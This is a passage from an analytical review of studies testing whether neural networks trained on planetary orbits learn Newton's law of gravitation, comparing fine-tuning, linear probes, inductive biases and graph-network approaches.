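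A test of invariance would change a planet's motion in mid-orbit. Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, in units where GM = 1, and its speed suddenly rises by 10%. Under Newton's law, it moves onto an ellipse that reaches out to a distance of 1.21/0.79, or about 1.53. A network that works out the next position from the planet's latest movements should follow the new ellipse almost at once. One that fits a single ellipse to all the positions in its input would keep predicting positions near the old circle for some time. Both networks could score equally well on undisturbed orbits. The five formula samples all came from the same undisturbed systems, so they don't show the range of changes under which the network's predictions hold.

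### Did fine-tuning erase the law?

The most direct criticism is that fine-tuning destroyed the physics it was supposed to reveal, as Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared ways of extracting the force from it. The least intrusive was to fit a linear probe to the network's activations without changing any weights. They scored each method on 50 sets of systems from outside the training range.

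| Method | Average error in the force | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 65% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 25% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 45% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 82% | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the weights in the deeper layers had changed by about 10%, and the researchers could read a planet's speed and its distance from the star less accurately than before. For Jupiter the correlation was about −0.9, meaning the fine-tuned network predicted a push away from the Sun. The researchers attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of exactly 1. Training on such data does not reward a network for retaining what it learned about other systems.

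This seems to explain the solar system result well, because there is only one Sun. It does not easily explain the experiment with five samples. According to Vafa and colleagues' appendix, the star masses in that experiment varied from 0.5 to 5, and two of the five formulas contain the star's mass.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network has learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to predict a simulated supernova. A linear probe found almost no trace of the gas's energy in them, but full fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71 and an error of only 18%, because it had taught the networks the task. Vafa and colleagues guarded against this for Othello and the line of places by also fine-tuning untrained networks, but for orbits they compared the transformer only with the oracle.

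The linear probe has a weakness of its own, which Internò and colleagues' theory brings out. They derive a limit on the probe's error of the form

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + a small remainder

Here ε is the network's error in predicting the next state, K measures how sharply the physical quantity curves as the state changes, and Var(x) is the spread of states. If this holds, a probe can read off quantities that do not curve too sharply from any network that predicts well enough, whatever method the network uses. A good probe result would then be evidence only that the network predicts accurately, which nobody disputed. Vafa and colleagues had already objected to probes on similar grounds, and the pendulum networks support their objection, because a probe could read the energy from networks that did not use it.

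The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered is also less Newtonian than they suggest. Their search returned candidates of increasing complexity, the simplest of which, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives a force that grows with distance. The best was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that they regard as noise. At a distance of 10, the 0.1/r² term is only 0.001, so the sine term would have to be even smaller for the whole formula to behave like gravity. None of the three formulas they list for the probe makes the force proportional to the star's mass, which varied in the training data. In the best one, that mass can appear only inside the sine term. The study is strong evidence that full fine-tuning on narrow data is a bad way to measure what this network had learned, but weaker evidence that the network had learned the inverse-square law.

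### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the transformer failed and try to find out why. They examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. A transformer has to learn from its data which of its 7,000 tokens stand for neighbouring places, and this one had done so only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinate from the network's internal code for each token with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud.

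Liu and colleagues go too far when they treat the poor map as fatal. They argue that a network without accurate distances cannot compute a force that depends on distance. But the network predicted positions to within about half a bin, so it must distinguish neighbouring places somehow, perhaps in later layers or in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. The poor map may well explain the probe's result, though. A network that does not treat neighbouring bins as neighbours will generalise erratically from only 100 examples of a task that depends smoothly on position.

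In small experiments with sine waves, they also fitted a formula for how the quality of the map depends on the number of tokens in the training data, D, and in the list, V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

For 20 billion training tokens and a list of 7,000, the formula gives about one ten-millionth, whereas the released network has 0.14. The two cases involve different kinds of data, but Liu and colleagues also found in their own larger runs that the improvement slowed well before that scale. Their formula is a regularity that holds only over a limited range, much like the cubic.

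They then changed three of the transformer's inductive biases:

- **Smoothness.** The network receives and predicts coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby places are similar from the start.
- **Stability.** During training, the researchers add random noise to the positions the network reads. Without it, small errors build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often falls into the star or flies away.
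- **Locality.** The network sees only the last two positions instead of a long history.

The first two changes made predictions more accurate than the best version with tokens. With the third, what a linear probe could recover depended on how much history the network saw. When the network saw two positions, the probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. When it saw 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

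The high figure for two positions is partly a consequence of the design. If a planet's positions at three successive moments are r₁, r₂ and r₃, with a time Δt between them, its acceleration is approximately

(r₃ − 2r₂ + r₁) / Δt²

The acceleration is a weighted sum of the three positions. The network receives r₁ and r₂ and has to produce r₃, so a linear probe can find the two components of the acceleration if the activations carry all three positions in readable form. The probe would then succeed even if no part of the network computed a force to make the prediction. A better test would be to change the readable force inside the network and see whether the prediction follows, as Liao and Cao did with energy. The sudden push would also be a better test.

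Every star in these simulations had the same mass, with GM equal to 1. The Newtonian network therefore resembles Model C, the formula for a single source, and the experiment doesn't show how it would perform with a heavier star. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not extract a formula, and that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. The lay summary in the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* claims only that such a network "begins to infer" the forces, whereas the preprint said it discovered them.

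The Keplerian network, which had the longer history, predicted orbits more accurately, and the researchers attributed this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. An engineer who considered only accuracy would choose it. On undisturbed ellipses that is also the sensible choice, for the same reason that Kepler's laws were as short as Newton's in the bit count.

### A network that starts with Newton's laws of motion

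Three years before the transformer study, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had recovered the law of gravitation from a network. They used 30 years of real data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network treats each pair of bodies separately. For each of the 465 pairs, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies, together with one adjustable number for each body, and returns a force. The program adds up the forces on a body and divides by that body's number:

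aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) × Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ, with Fⱼᵢ = −Fᵢⱼ

Training adjusts both the weights and the numbers vᵢ until the predicted accelerations match the observed ones. The division builds in Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, so vᵢ acts as a mass. The minus sign builds in his third law, that two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces. The researchers also rotated the data for the whole solar system by a random angle at each training step to encourage the network to treat all directions alike.

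They then searched for a formula that matched the small network's outputs at 500 points it had not trained on, and the best one was Newton's law of gravitation. When they refitted the masses using the formula, the values almost exactly matched the known ones. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. Lemos and colleagues add that the formula should work at any scale, including for galaxies, while the network is accurate only for inputs like those it trained on.

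Because so much mechanics was already built in, the network only had to learn how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that no method discovers a theory without assumptions. The design also determined in advance which part of the network should contain the law, so the researchers could search that part directly, without fine-tuning or a probe.

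Their data were also more informative. In the real solar system the Moon goes round a moving Earth, and the planets disturb one another, so separate Keplerian ellipses around the Sun do not summarise the motions. The motions also carry information about the masses, because if two bodies pull on each other with equal force, the ratio of the resulting accelerations is the inverse of the ratio of their masses. The transformer's training data lacked this information about the planets' masses because the planets in it exerted no force on other bodies.

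Vafa and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the built-in laws of motion, but the studies differ in both their networks and their data, and either difference could be responsible. Training an ordinary transformer on simulated systems with moons, and with planets that attract one another, would help to separate the two explanations, because ellipses alone would no longer be enough to predict every orbit.
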